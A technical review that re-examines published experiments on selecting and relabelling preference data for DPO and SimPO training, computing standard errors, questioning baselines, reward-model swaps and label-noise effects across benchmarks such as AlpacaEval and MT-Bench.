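A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another set of the same kind would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance difference. For a score that is either a win or a loss, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

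standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the win rate and n the number of questions. For a difference between two models, he squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the root.

With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, the formula gives 1.13 points for a win rate of 11.71% and 1.22 for 13.86%, so the gain of 2.15 has a standard error of 1.66. That puts it at 1.3 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +5.4. The same calculation for the other length-controlled gains gives:

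| Selector / labeller | DPO gain (standard error) | Ratio | SimPO gain (standard error) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM / ArmoRM | +6.88 (1.79) | 3.8 | +4.40 (1.92) | 2.3 |
| ArmoRM / OpenAssistant | +2.15 (1.66) | 1.3 | +0.99 (1.67) | 0.6 |
| OpenAssistant / OpenAssistant | +0.64 (1.87) | 0.3 | +5.77 (1.55) | 3.7 |

The DPO gain was 4.73 points smaller under OpenAssistant labels than under ArmoRM. This drop is calculated from four models and has a standard error of 2.44, which puts it 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of about 2. The gain itself clears that threshold under ArmoRM but not under OpenAssistant labels, which is not enough to conclude that it vanished. DPO retained 31% of its gain, with a 95% interval from about −17% to just over 100%. The interval for SimPO is wider, from about −80% to 240%.

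The formula agrees well with published standard errors for raw win rates. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the errors calculated by the official AlpacaEval software. For a DPO model with a raw win rate of 16.77%, the software gave 1.3176 points, and the formula gives 1.32. *AlphaPO* (2025) reports smaller errors than the formula gives, such as 1.40 instead of 1.70 for a raw win rate of 36.84%. This is probably because the judge can return a probability instead of a plain win or loss, and the formula overestimates the error for fractional scores, as Miller points out.

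Length control, however, increases the uncertainty. Dubois and colleagues' correction predicts the length-controlled win rate from the raw judgments, and the raw win rates here are low. With OpenAssistant labels and DPO, they were 7.90% and 7.99%, equivalent to about 64 wins each. Carrying the raw error through the regression's log-odds, and treating the length effect as known, raises the standard error of the 2.15-point gain from 1.66 to about 2.1.

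A better analysis would compare the models question by question, since they all answered the same ones. If two models tend to win on the same questions, part of the chance error cancels in the difference. Miller recommends this paired comparison, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that in controlled experiments such methods can detect differences several times smaller. With a correlation of 0.3 between the models' results, the 2.15-point gain would be 1.5 standard errors from zero and the drop from 6.88 would be 2.3, which is enough to make the drop significant. The remaining gain would need a correlation of nearly 0.6 to be significant. The actual correlation can't be calculated from the published averages, because that requires the results for each question.

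MT-Bench is much noisier. Its win rates fit 160 judged turns if a tie counts as half a win, since 39.7% is then 63.5 wins and 47.8% is 76.5. The 8.1-point gain between them is the largest in the main experiment, but its standard error is 5.5 points, so it is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. The two turns of a conversation also aren't independent, and if they always had the same outcome, the standard error would rise to 7.8 points.

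The larger Evol-Instruct gains after the label change are no more reliable. With 218 instructions, each gain has an error of about 4.5 points, so chance could easily explain the growth from 2.5 to 6.7. Counting how many measures improved doesn't make the evidence much stronger. Twelve coin flips give eight or more heads 19% of the time, and the 12 measures provide less evidence than 12 flips because several of them grade the same responses.

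### Differences between training runs

The calculation so far accounts only for noise from the choice of questions. Judging adds noise too, since *SGDPO* (2025) found that GPT's assessments of identical content varied notably more on AlpacaEval 2 than on MT-Bench. Lee and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate for the starting model of 7.49% in some tables and 7.15% in others, while its MT-Bench and Evol-Instruct figures stay the same. They probably judged it on AlpacaEval twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If that held here, even the main DPO gain would fall from 3.8 standard errors to between 1.5 and 2.3.

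Retraining is the more serious source of variation. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because they see the examples in a different random order. Lee and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so readers cannot tell how much of the gains comes from this variation.

The uncurated baselines suggest that something besides the selector changed between the experiments and had a large effect on scores. The selector plays no part in the uncurated data, so the uncurated DPO model with OpenAssistant labels should score the same whether ArmoRM or OpenAssistant selected the refined data. It scored 11.71% in one experiment and 16.56% in the other. The equivalent SimPO baselines scored 12.32% and 8.07%. Both gaps are about 2.8 standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain them.

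The measured gains depend heavily on the baselines. With OpenAssistant in both roles, the refined DPO model scored 17.20%, a gain of 0.64 points over its baseline of 16.56%. If the baselines were exchanged, the DPO gain would be 5.49 points, measured from 11.71%, and the SimPO gain would fall from 5.77 to 1.52 points. DPO would then appear to benefit most and SimPO hardly at all, the reverse of the published result.

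An ArmoRM baseline also shifted when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with a Llama-3-8B model they had trained to give feedback and rewrite instructions. ArmoRM again labelled the data, and the setup was nominally the same as in the main experiment, but the uncurated DPO model scored 17.59%, compared with 11.90% before. The gain from curation was 1.41 points. A weaker rewriter may partly explain why this gain was smaller, but it can't explain the 5.69-point difference between the baselines, because their data was never rewritten. That difference equals most of the gain in the main experiment.

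Possible causes include different samples of UltraFeedback and different training settings. DPO can be sensitive to these settings. In *LSC-DPO* (2026), raising β, which controls how strongly DPO penalizes drift from the reference model, from 0.01 to 0.05 cut DPO's length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 10.4%. Lee and colleagues searched over both values and chose 0.01 for Llama. If each table used the same settings for its curated and uncurated runs, much of the variation should cancel in the gain. It would not cancel in the retention figures here, which all divide one table's gain by another's.

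Tuning may also have favoured the main experiment. The researchers tried five thresholds, and DPO did best at around 0.13, the value used in the main runs. If they chose it from the benchmark results, some of the 6.88 points is luck. If all five settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best one would look better than it is by an average of 1.16 standard errors of a single win rate, or about 1.6 points. Choosing the threshold this way would make a somewhat smaller gain normal in the next experiment, whichever reward model it used.

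### Two OpenAssistant models

Another possible explanation for the baselines with OpenAssistant labels is that the labels came from two different models. The section on the labeller swap cites a reference that names a base-size model, while a footnote elsewhere and the appendix on the runs with OpenAssistant in both roles name a larger one, large-v2.

The two reward models differ considerably in quality. The model card for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* reports how often each model picks the response that people preferred. On Anthropic's collection of human preferences, the base model picked it 54.5% of the time and large-v2 69.3%. Much of this difference is probably due to training data, since the card for large-v2 lists that collection and the page for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-base* doesn't. On comparisons of web-based answers, the two were closer, at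 59.1% and 61.6%.

Even large-v2 may be a weak labeller for these instructions. EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, a model card from an individual developer, reports that large-v2 has 60.1% agreement with UltraFeedback's test labels. Those labels come from a language model rather than people, so the figure isn't strictly a measure of accuracy. Still, a labeller that disagrees this often with the standard labels could shrink a gain by mislabelling pairs. A smaller gain with large-v2 would then not be evidence that the gain with ArmoRM came from ArmoRM's quirks.

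One problem with that explanation is that poor labels should also have hurt the uncurated data. With DPO, the baseline fell only from 11.90% with ArmoRM's labels to 11.71% with OpenAssistant's, while the score with refined data fell by nearly five points. One possible reason is that refinement makes the responses harder to tell apart. Lee and colleagues expect it to improve the rejected responses and so narrow many margins, and labellers disagree most often when margins are narrow. The paper doesn't report how many labels changed in either dataset, though those counts would be an easy way to check.

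Lee and colleagues give no separate threshold for the runs with OpenAssistant as selector and state that the settings follow the main experiment. A cut-off of 0.13 suits ArmoRM's scale but not an OpenAssistant model's, and EvalForge warns against thresholding such scores across prompts. If the researchers kept 0.13, GPT-4o may have rewritten a very different share of the instructions, so the runs could differ in the amount of curation as well as the selector.

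### Online runs with PairRM labels

Lee and colleagues say their method also works with a second reward model, PairRM. They used it in online training, where the language model repeatedly generates new data and trains on them. Llama-3-8B first trained on a small set of labelled pairs, then on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new pairs in three successive rounds. Before each round, GPT-4o rewrote every instruction once, so no selector was involved.

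| Measure, after three rounds with PairRM labels | Original instructions | Refined instructions |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench win rate | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| MT-Bench score | 5.40 | 5.33 |
| Evol-Instruct win rate | 47.0 | 44.3 |
| Evol-Instruct score | 6.39 | 6.61 |
| AlpacaEval raw win rate | 11.78 | 11.51 |
| AlpacaEval length-controlled win rate | 19.92 | 20.62 |

Two of the six measures improved, three fell and one stayed level. The length-controlled gain was 0.7 points, up from 0.14 after two rounds, but this is only about a third of its standard error. On their own, these results give almost no support to the claim that refinement works with PairRM.

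They aren't evidence that the gain depends on ArmoRM, either. Two other online variants used the language model's own implicit rewards to label the pairs, and their length-controlled gains were just as small, at 0.29 and 0.41 points. One of these variants gained 7.1 points in raw win rate, but that may reflect longer answers as much as better ones. Something about the online setting seems to reduce the length-controlled gain regardless of what labels the pairs. The experiment has no online run with ArmoRM as the labeller, which would have allowed a fair comparison.

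### The human check

The researchers also compared the reward model's decisions with human judgments on 30 instructions, each with two responses. The pipeline had selected 15 of these instructions for refinement and passed over the other 15. Three annotators judged each case, and their majority judgment matched the decision to refine or not in 76.7% of cases and the choice of the better response in 71.4%.

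The 95% intervals are wide because there are so few cases. An agreement of 76.7% is 23 out of 30, with an interval from 59% to 88%. The other figure doesn't match any whole number out of 30, but it fits 20 out of 28, so two cases may have been dropped. Its interval would then be 53% to 85%. Chance agreement is 50% for both, so the reward model probably does better than guessing, but the check can't establish much more than that.

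The figure for refinement may also be too favourable. The annotators were told to look at both responses first, and to mark the instruction for refinement if it had made either response poor. This is close to the pipeline's own rule of judging an instruction by its worse response. Someone who read only the instruction might have decided differently. The researchers ran no such check on the OpenAssistant model, so it is unclear which of the two labellers was closer to human preference.

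### How far the conclusion holds

The best evidence that the benefit is not specific to one reward model comes from pooling the results with OpenAssistant labels. All four length-controlled gains are positive, and they average 2.4 points with a sampling error of about 0.8, which puts the average 2.8 standard errors above zero. But that average depends heavily on the SimPO run with the unusually low baseline of 8.07%, barely above the 7.15% of the model before preference training. Without that run, the average is 1.3 points with an error of 1.0. Refinement plausibly helps under OpenAssistant labels, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

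This measure gives little support to the stronger claim that a gain of the original size carries over. The smaller gains also don't establish that ArmoRM's biases produced the difference. In the main experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, with ArmoRM in both roles. The length-controlled gains were 1.65 points for DPO and 0.57 for SimPO, lower than the corresponding Llama gains with OpenAssistant labels. Changing the language model but not the reward model reduced the gain at least as much as changing the labeller did.

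In every one of these comparisons, GPT-4o either rewrote the instructions or supplied the examples from which the Llama rewriter learned, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini graded the results. This could bias the grades, though only indirectly, because GPT-4o wrote instructions and not the responses that the model learned from. If its rewrites draw out the kind of answer that GPT-4o models rate highly, the resulting gain would persist even if another reward model replaced ArmoRM.

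## What happens when another model selects the data

In the instruction-refinement experiment, scores on the unedited data shifted when the selector changed, so the selector's contribution is unclear. A cleaner test would change only the model that chooses the data. Guo and colleagues came close when they chose prompts with three reward models of different sizes. In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the quality scorer in a method that selects image-and-text training data. The advantage mostly persisted after both changes, but the three reward models are closely related, and the image-and-text data aren't preference pairs.

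### Preference variance

Guo and colleagues start from the idea that a prompt teaches a model little if all its responses are about equally good. Take two random responses, a and b, to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that a beats b, and preference variance measures how much this probability varies from pair to pair:

PVar = variance of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

Strictly, r is the implicit reward of the model in training, which changes at every step. To select prompts before training, Guo and colleagues use a fixed external reward model instead. They sample five responses, which make 20 ordered pairs. The average probability over these pairs is always one half, because each pair appears in both orders. The estimate is therefore

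PVar ≈ (1/20) × sum over ordered pairs of (probability − 1/2)²

It is 0 when all five scores are equal and approaches 0.25 when they are all far apart. The usual alternative is to rank prompts by their reward gap, the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Three invented sets of scores illustrate how the two measures differ:

| Scores of the five responses | Reward gap | Preference variance |
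|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 4 | 0.093 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.129 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 10 | 0.100 |

Ranking by reward gap puts the third prompt first because of a single response that the reward model may have overrated. Ranking by preference variance puts the second prompt first, because no pair can contribute more than 0.25, however large its gap. Preference variance should therefore depend less on errors specific to one reward model.

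That protection disappears on some scales. ArmoRM's scores for one prompt lie so close together that the sigmoid is nearly linear over their range. Preference variance then becomes one eighth of the ordinary variance of the scores, and the sigmoid no longer limits the effect of an outlier. Guo and colleagues used only Skywork reward models as selectors. Their preference variances ran from near 0 to 0.25, which requires scores several points apart, so they never tested the measure on a compressed scale.

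Preference variance also doesn't depend on which response is better. Reversing the sign of every score leaves the squared distances unchanged, so a reward model with reversed scores would select the same prompts. Two reward models can therefore disagree on the order of the responses and still select the same prompts, as long as they agree on which prompts produce widely spread scores.

### What the gradient bound covers

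Guo and colleagues back the measure with a theorem about the gradient, the change in the model's parameters that a prompt calls for:

gradient size ≤ C × PVar^(1/3)

Here PVar uses the implicit reward, and C depends on β, response length and the model's sensitivity to its parameters. The proof separates pairs whose probability is close to one half from the rest. The first group can contribute only a little, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the size of the second. Because the bound scales with the cube root of preference variance, the variance has to fall by a factor of eight to halve the bound.

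A second result, Theorem 4.2, replaces this PVar with the estimate from the external reward model, plus an error term. In the appendix's derivation, the error is the sum of three parts:

- twice the largest difference between the model's implicit reward and the true reward
- twice the largest error of the external reward model
- six times the distance between the pairs of responses that the model produces now and those it produced at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1

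The error term can be large compared with preference variance, which can't exceed 0.25. Once the error term reaches 0.25, the theorem adds no information. This happens if the reward model misjudges a single possible response by an eighth of a point, or if the distribution of response pairs shifts by about 4%. Real reward models surely make bigger mistakes than that.

One step of the proof shows that if two reward models' scores never differ by more than Δ, their preference variances differ by at most 2Δ. This bound can be loose, because a second model that adds ten points to every score has a Δ of ten but selects the same prompts.

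Even a tight bound would limit only the size of the gradient. Whether the change improves the model depends on the labels, because a mislabelled pair can produce a large gradient in the wrong direction.

The theorem does not use the labels, because it treats the chosen and rejected responses as two independent draws from the model. At the start of DPO, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit reward and the preference variance are zero, and the theorem gives a gradient of zero. Actual DPO training changes the model from the first step, because the labels determine which response to make more likely. The case for preference variance therefore has to rest on the experiments.

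### Three selectors from one family

In the basic experiment, the 8B Skywork model scored five responses to each prompt and labelled the best one chosen and the worst one rejected. Guo and colleagues then trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest preference variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest variance. Models trained on the high-variance half beat those trained on the random half on length-controlled AlpacaEval in all eight combinations of two language models, two datasets and two values of β. The leads ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points and averaged 1.7. They report a standard error of 1 to 2 points for each score. If it is 1.5, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.1, so none of the leads is convincing alone, though all eight favour the high-variance half.

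The experiment used Skywork reward models with 8, 3 and 1 billion parameters to select data from two datasets, HH-RLHF and WebGPT. Each model made three selections, each containing half the data: the half with the highest preference variance, the half with the largest reward gaps, and the half with the lowest preference variance. The table shows the high-variance half's lead over the other two on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percentage points.

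| Dataset | Selector | Over large gap, raw | Over large gap, length-controlled | Over low variance, raw | Over low variance, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 8B | +2.0 | +0.4 | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 3B | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 1B | +1.0 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +2.6 |
| WebGPT | 8B | +1.4 | +0.5 | +3.1 | +1.7 |
| WebGPT | 3B | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.4 | +2.7 |
| WebGPT | 1B | +1.5 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +1.1 |

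Selecting for high variance wins every comparison. Guo and colleagues claim that its lead over selecting by reward gap widens significantly with the 1B selector, but this is wrong for the raw win rate on HH-RLHF, where the lead halves from 2.0 points to 1.0. On WebGPT the raw lead barely changes. The length-controlled leads are larger with the 1B selector than with the 8B, but largest with the 3B. None of these leads exceeds its standard error, so the table can't establish a trend in either direction.

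The raw lead over the low-variance half changes more regularly, shrinking with each smaller selector on both datasets. With the 1B model as selector, the lead is 59% of the 8B model's on HH-RLHF and 65% on WebGPT. This would make sense if smaller reward models were worse at recognising useful prompts. But the length-controlled leads don't follow this pattern, and on HH-RLHF they grow from 0.1 to 2.6.

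Neither lead is a gain in the sense used so far, because the swap experiment did not include a run on a random half of the data or on the full data. The high-variance prompts could be ahead only because the low-variance prompts are unusually bad.

It is also unclear which model labelled the pairs. The 8B model may have labelled all of them, or each selector may have labelled its own, in which case the selector and the labeller changed together. The researchers could also have used the human choices that come with HH-RLHF. The raw win rates for high-variance data are between 39.9% and 41.1% for every selector, so any change of labeller did little harm.

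The bigger weakness is that all three selectors are Skywork models built on Llama 3 models. They differ in size but may well share training data and biases. The swap is reasonable evidence that a smaller reward model can replace a larger one from the same family as selector, but it doesn't establish that a reward model from a different family could. A run with ArmoRM would have been much more informative.

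### A tenth of UltraFeedback

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues used the 8B Skywork model to pick the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, but kept the dataset's original labels for the training pairs.

| Measure | Before DPO | 10% of the data | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 24.8 | 34.3 | 32.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 24.2 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
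| Arena-Hard | 21.3 | 30.3 | 28.8 |

The length-controlled gain is 1.8 points, about one standard error. Skywork's errors can't have entered through the labels here, so this gain, though small, is a fairer measure of selection than one obtained when a single reward model both labels and selects the data.

Guo and colleagues call the original labels human annotations, but Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) report in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that GPT-4 assigned UltraFeedback's scores. This fits the phrase "scaled AI feedback" in the title of the dataset's paper. The experiment therefore doesn't show that less human annotation is needed. A related model, GPT-4 Turbo, also judges both benchmarks. That affects the 10% model and the full-data model alike, but another judge might still produce a different result.

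A more serious problem is that no model was trained on a random 10% of the data. The full-data model's raw win rate peaked after about 64% of the training data and ended 0.1 points lower, so the last third produced no measurable gain. A random tenth might therefore have done as well as the selected tenth.

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) used the opposite rule, keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They report that their models beat full-data training in over 67.5% of cases. If a tenth of the data can beat the full set under either rule, it is more plausible that some of the advantage comes from the smaller amount of training. However, they also report that their method did better than five other selection methods using equal amounts of data.

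### Replacing the quality scorer in Data-DPO

Sun and colleagues included random subsets of the same size. Despite its name, Data-DPO selects examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer, rather than preference pairs for DPO. The models being fine-tuned take both images and text.

The method scores each example by adding three numbers. The first estimates how much the target model would benefit from the example. Sun and colleagues train the model for one step on a batch of 1,024 examples, record how much the loss on each example falls, and discard the update. After 16 rounds, a small reward model learns to predict which examples show larger drops in loss. The second number is a quality rating from another model, and the third is higher for examples that differ from those already selected.

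To test the quality rating, Sun and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL-4B with LLaVA-OneVision-4B, a scorer from a different model family. Scores are percentages of full-data performance, averaged over benchmarks.

| Data selected | Random selection | Original scorer | Replacement scorer | Share of lead over random kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.96 | 100.76 | 101.23 | 106% |
| 10% | 95.30 | 102.63 | 100.53 | 71% |
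| 15% | 93.82 | 102.70 | 103.76 | 112% |

The lead holds at all three sizes and grows at two. The gains over the full data, which scores 100 by definition, are much smaller, and retention varies widely, at 162%, 20% and 139%. Some of this variation is surely noise, since random selection did 1.5 points worse with 15% of the data than with 10%, and it is hard to see why more random data would hurt.

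The quality rating is only one of three terms, so most of the lead could survive even if the replacement scorer were useless. At the 10% size, the method scored 99.26 without any quality rating. The original scorer raised that by 3.37 points and the replacement by 1.27, only 38% as much. The same calculation isn't possible for the other two sizes, where the replacement did better than the original. Sun and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't depend on one source of quality scores, which is fair but weaker than claiming that two quality scorers are interchangeable.

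They also changed the model that supplies the first number, replacing the untrained target with a copy that had already trained on a random 5% of the data. The lead over random selection fell from 7.80 points to 0.21 at the 5% size, from 7.33 to 2.46 at 10%, and from 8.88 to 7.90 at 15%. This measure is supposed to reflect what one particular model still has to learn, so its failure to transfer isn't evidence of a hidden bias. But it does mean that one selector can't always replace another, even when one is a copy of the other with a little more training.

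### Rescoring five preference datasets

Djuhera and colleagues used FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to check the existing labels in five open datasets and then select data. They scored both responses in every pair. In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, the chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The share was higher in Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected response is usually a program with a deliberate bug.

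If margins are normally distributed, the formula for two labellers' agreement converts 70–80% agreement into a correlation of 0.59 to 0.81. That is not unusual for two imperfect scorers, so FsfairX's disagreement with 20–30% of the labels doesn't mean those labels are wrong. Either FsfairX or the label could be mistaken, and some pairs have no right answer, since GPT-4 sometimes gave both UltraFeedback responses the same score. FsfairX also isn't fully independent of these datasets, because its training data included UltraFeedback, which makes up part of TuluDPO.

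The researchers then built a new mixture, UltraMix. The first version kept pairs with a good or excellent prompt and a chosen response that was preferred by FsfairX and scored above a cut-off set for each dataset. It left out duplicates and the easiest prompts. This version did poorly on coding and following instructions, so they added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, and later 3,000 pairs about information and reasoning. The final mixture has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

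They trained eight language models on each version and tested them on 14 benchmarks:

| Training data | Average lead over TuluDPO, eight models | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 170,000 pairs | +0.24 | 6 of 8 |
| With mathematics and code, 187,000 pairs | +1.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Final version, 190,000 pairs | +1.64 | 8 of 8 |

Answer keys and programs score the benchmarks, so FsfairX's preferences can't directly inflate the results. UltraMix's scores are therefore better evidence of a real improvement than a win rate from a judge with similar preferences. However, most of the improvement came from the pairs added later, and the first filter contributed little. Those pairs also had to pass the FsfairX check, but the researchers chose which subjects to add after seeing where the first version was weak, so a better balance of subjects explains the improvement at least as well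 as better labels do.

In a smaller experiment, Djuhera and colleagues tested the label check alone. They took HelpSteer3, a collection of human-labelled comparisons, and removed only the pairs where FsfairX preferred the rejected response. Two leaderboard averages rose by 0.52 and 0.40 points for a Llama model, and by 0.28 and 0.29 for a Qwen model. The check may therefore help slightly even when people supplied the labels, though repeated runs would help confirm gains this small.

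The researchers also compared FsfairX's margins with those of a Skywork reward model on TuluDPO and ORPO, and found similar distributions. Similar distributions don't imply similar selections, because two reward models could each score the rejected response higher in a quarter of the pairs without any of those pairs being the same. Building a second UltraMix with the Skywork scores would have tested the selector properly, but the published comparison covers only the distributions.

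### R.I.P. and filters based on agreement

Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced R.I.P., the prompt filter that lowered the score in the refinement experiment. They assume that weak prompts lead to poor and widely varying responses, so the filter discards a prompt when the rejected response has a low reward or when the two responses' rewards are far apart. Selecting by preference variance would favour many of the prompts that R.I.P. discards for a large reward gap.

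Djuhera and colleagues tested what they call RIP-style filtering, but their version keeps the pairs with the largest gaps, which is nearly the reverse of R.I.P. On HelpSteer3, keeping the top 40% of pairs by gap lowered both leaderboard averages for both models, by 0.24 to 1.51 points. This is evidence against relying on large gaps alone, not against R.I.P., and the test did not include a random 40% of pairs for comparison.

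Another problem is that the table for their larger comparison probably lists one set of results under two names. The model trained with the RIP-style filter and UltraMix's quality filter together has the same scores, to two decimals, as the first UltraMix version on all 14 benchmarks, for both Llama and Qwen. Two separate training runs would almost never match that closely.

The FsfairX check in effect keeps a pair only if two scorers agree on it. The data curation process for Skywork-Reward-V2, a later family of reward models, also keeps pairs on which several scorers agree. In the earlier worked example, requiring two scorers to agree raised the share of correct labels from 72% to 81%. Requiring three such scorers to agree raises it to 86% but leaves only 56% of the pairs.

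Some of this improvement occurs because unanimous pairs tend to differ more in quality. Filtering for unanimous pairs can't remove shared bias, and can make later test results look too good. Relabelling UltraMix with FsfairX would change almost nothing, since the researchers had already dropped the pairs it disagreed with. A fair test needs a reward model that wasn't used in the filter.

### Easy examples or hard ones

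Researchers disagree about whether to keep easy pairs, where one response is clearly better, or hard ones. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, ranked pairs with a reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. Training on pairs with large score gaps consistently did better, especially for smaller language models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full data. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) ranked pairs by validation loss and also favoured easy ones, but Qi and colleagues found that hard pairs worked better.

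| Work | How it ranks examples | Whose scores it uses | What did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wibisono and colleagues | reward gap in a pair | an assumed oracle | large gaps |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | validation loss on a pair | the language model's own loss | low loss |
| Qi and colleagues | implicit reward gap in a pair | a DPO-trained model and its reference | small gaps |
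| Guo and colleagues | preference variance of a prompt | Skywork reward models | high variance |

Some of the conflict comes from definitions. Guo and colleagues argue that gradients are small when preference probabilities are near one half, while Qi and colleagues argue that they are largest there. Both can be right because they describe different gradients. Qi and colleagues consider labelled pairs, where DPO's weight shrinks as the chosen response's implicit reward rises relative to the rejected one's. Guo and colleagues average over both orders of each unlabelled pair, so the gradients for the two orders cancel when their weights are equal.

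Neither argument is enough to decide which data to select. Qi and colleagues usually measure the gap with one model and train another. At the start of training, the second model weights every pair equally, however small the gap was under the first. The gradient also depends on how much the two responses differ, so a pair of nearly identical responses has a small gap but provides little training signal.

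Qi and colleagues also rank by the signed gap, so the DPO-trained model may prefer the rejected response in the pairs they rank first. If that model contradicted labels as often as FsfairX does, the lowest 10% would all be contradicted pairs, which UltraMix excludes. In their theoretical argument, Qi and colleagues assume that such pairs don't occur in well-aligned data. Some contradicted pairs may still be useful, because the implicit reward is sometimes wrong and the label may be correct.

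Differences in definition can't fully explain the disagreement, though. The DPO loss on a pair always falls as its implicit reward gap grows, so the pairs with the highest loss are the ones with the smallest signed gap. If *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* uses the DPO loss as its validation loss, as seems likely, it ranks pairs in almost the same way as Qi and colleagues do, yet reaches the opposite conclusion. It found that dropping difficult pairs helped all four model architectures on both datasets. Shuffling the remaining easy pairs worked about as well as training on them in order of difficulty, so the benefit came mostly from leaving out the hard ones.

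Label quality may be part of the explanation. Difficult pairs did more damage in a version of UltraFeedback known to contain mislabelled examples than in a cleaner dataset. But Wibisono and colleagues found that easy pairs kept their advantage even with noisy reward estimates, and that the advantage depended on the size of the language model. The amount of data kept may matter too, since Qi and colleagues found that keeping 10–15% worked best for their method. A useful experiment would apply both rankings to the same pairs, train the same language model on equal amounts of data from each, and include a random subset for comparison.

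How well a gain survives a change of labeller should also depend on whether the data was selected for small or large margins. Labellers disagree most where margins are small, so new labels would change data selected for small margins far more than data selected for large ones.

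## What happens when another model labels the pairs

When the responses stay the same, a new labeller can only reverse which response in a pair is preferred or, if it picks the best and worst of several samples, pair different responses.

Relabelling can flip many preferences without making the data worse overall. The two labellers in the earlier worked example, whose margins correlate at 0.6, disagree on 29.5% of pairs. They are equally accurate, so each is right on half of those pairs. Replacing one with the other makes about 15% of the labels wrong and corrects another 15%, so the chosen responses are as good on average as before. A less accurate new labeller would make them worse, which may have happened when Lee and colleagues relabelled their data with an OpenAssistant model.

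Most flips also fall on close pairs. The chosen response's average lead, measured by the first labeller's scores, shrinks to 60% of its original size, which matches the correlation. If the same number of flips fell on pairs at random, the lead would shrink to 41%.

DPO averages out some of the remaining noise. At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so a wrongly flipped pair cancels a similar pair with the right label. If a share ε of labels flip at random, the average gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 1 − 2ε of its original size. At 30% flips it is 0.4 of the original, and it vanishes only at 50%. A gain from curation can therefore survive many random flips, though it may shrink. Systematic flips, such as those caused by a bonus for headings, don't cancel this way.

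The second labeller reverses fewer pairs when the first has picked the best and worst of five samples. The first labeller's scores for these two responses differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average, and at that distance the second labeller would rank them in the same order 89% of the time. It may still pick a different best or worst response from the five, so the training text can change a good deal even though few pairs are reversed. How much this matters depends on whether DPO is more sensitive to the chosen response or to the rejected one.

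### The chosen response matters most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the model that DPO would reach with unlimited training. Let w(y) be the probability that a response y appears as the chosen one, and l(y) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, then:

p(y) = q(y) × (w(y) / l(y))^(1/β) / Z

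Here q is the reference model, and Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula shows how a labeller's preferences affect the trained model. Suppose a certain response makes up 30% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The ratio is 1.5, and with β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the response's probability by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, before rescaling. If 30% of labels then flip at random, the shares become 27% and 23%, and the factor drops to roughly 5, which still favours the response. Real training stops long before this optimum, but the exponent explains how a slight preference in the labels can become a strong one in the trained model.

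The formula also contains the reason to expect an asymmetry. Where w is near zero, the ratio is near zero for a wide range of values of l, so it makes little difference which bad responses the labeller rejects. To test this, Pan and colleagues scored several responses per prompt with a Skywork reward model of 27 billion parameters, and sorted them into five levels of quality. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations, with three runs for each. These are its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where it scored 12.7% before DPO:

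| Chosen response | Rejected response | Open Assistant 2 data | UltraFeedback data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the score by 5.7 points on one dataset and 10.7 on the other. Changing the rejected response moved it by at most 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. Pan and colleagues report no steady trend for the rejected response, but on UltraFeedback the win rate rises slightly at every step as the rejected response gets worse.

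Better chosen responses also widen the gap between the two responses in a pair, so the table can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of the gap. A further experiment kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. With the gap held nearly constant, raising the quality of the chosen responses by 2.2 reward points added 8.7 points to the win rate, and raising it by 3.0 added 7.1.

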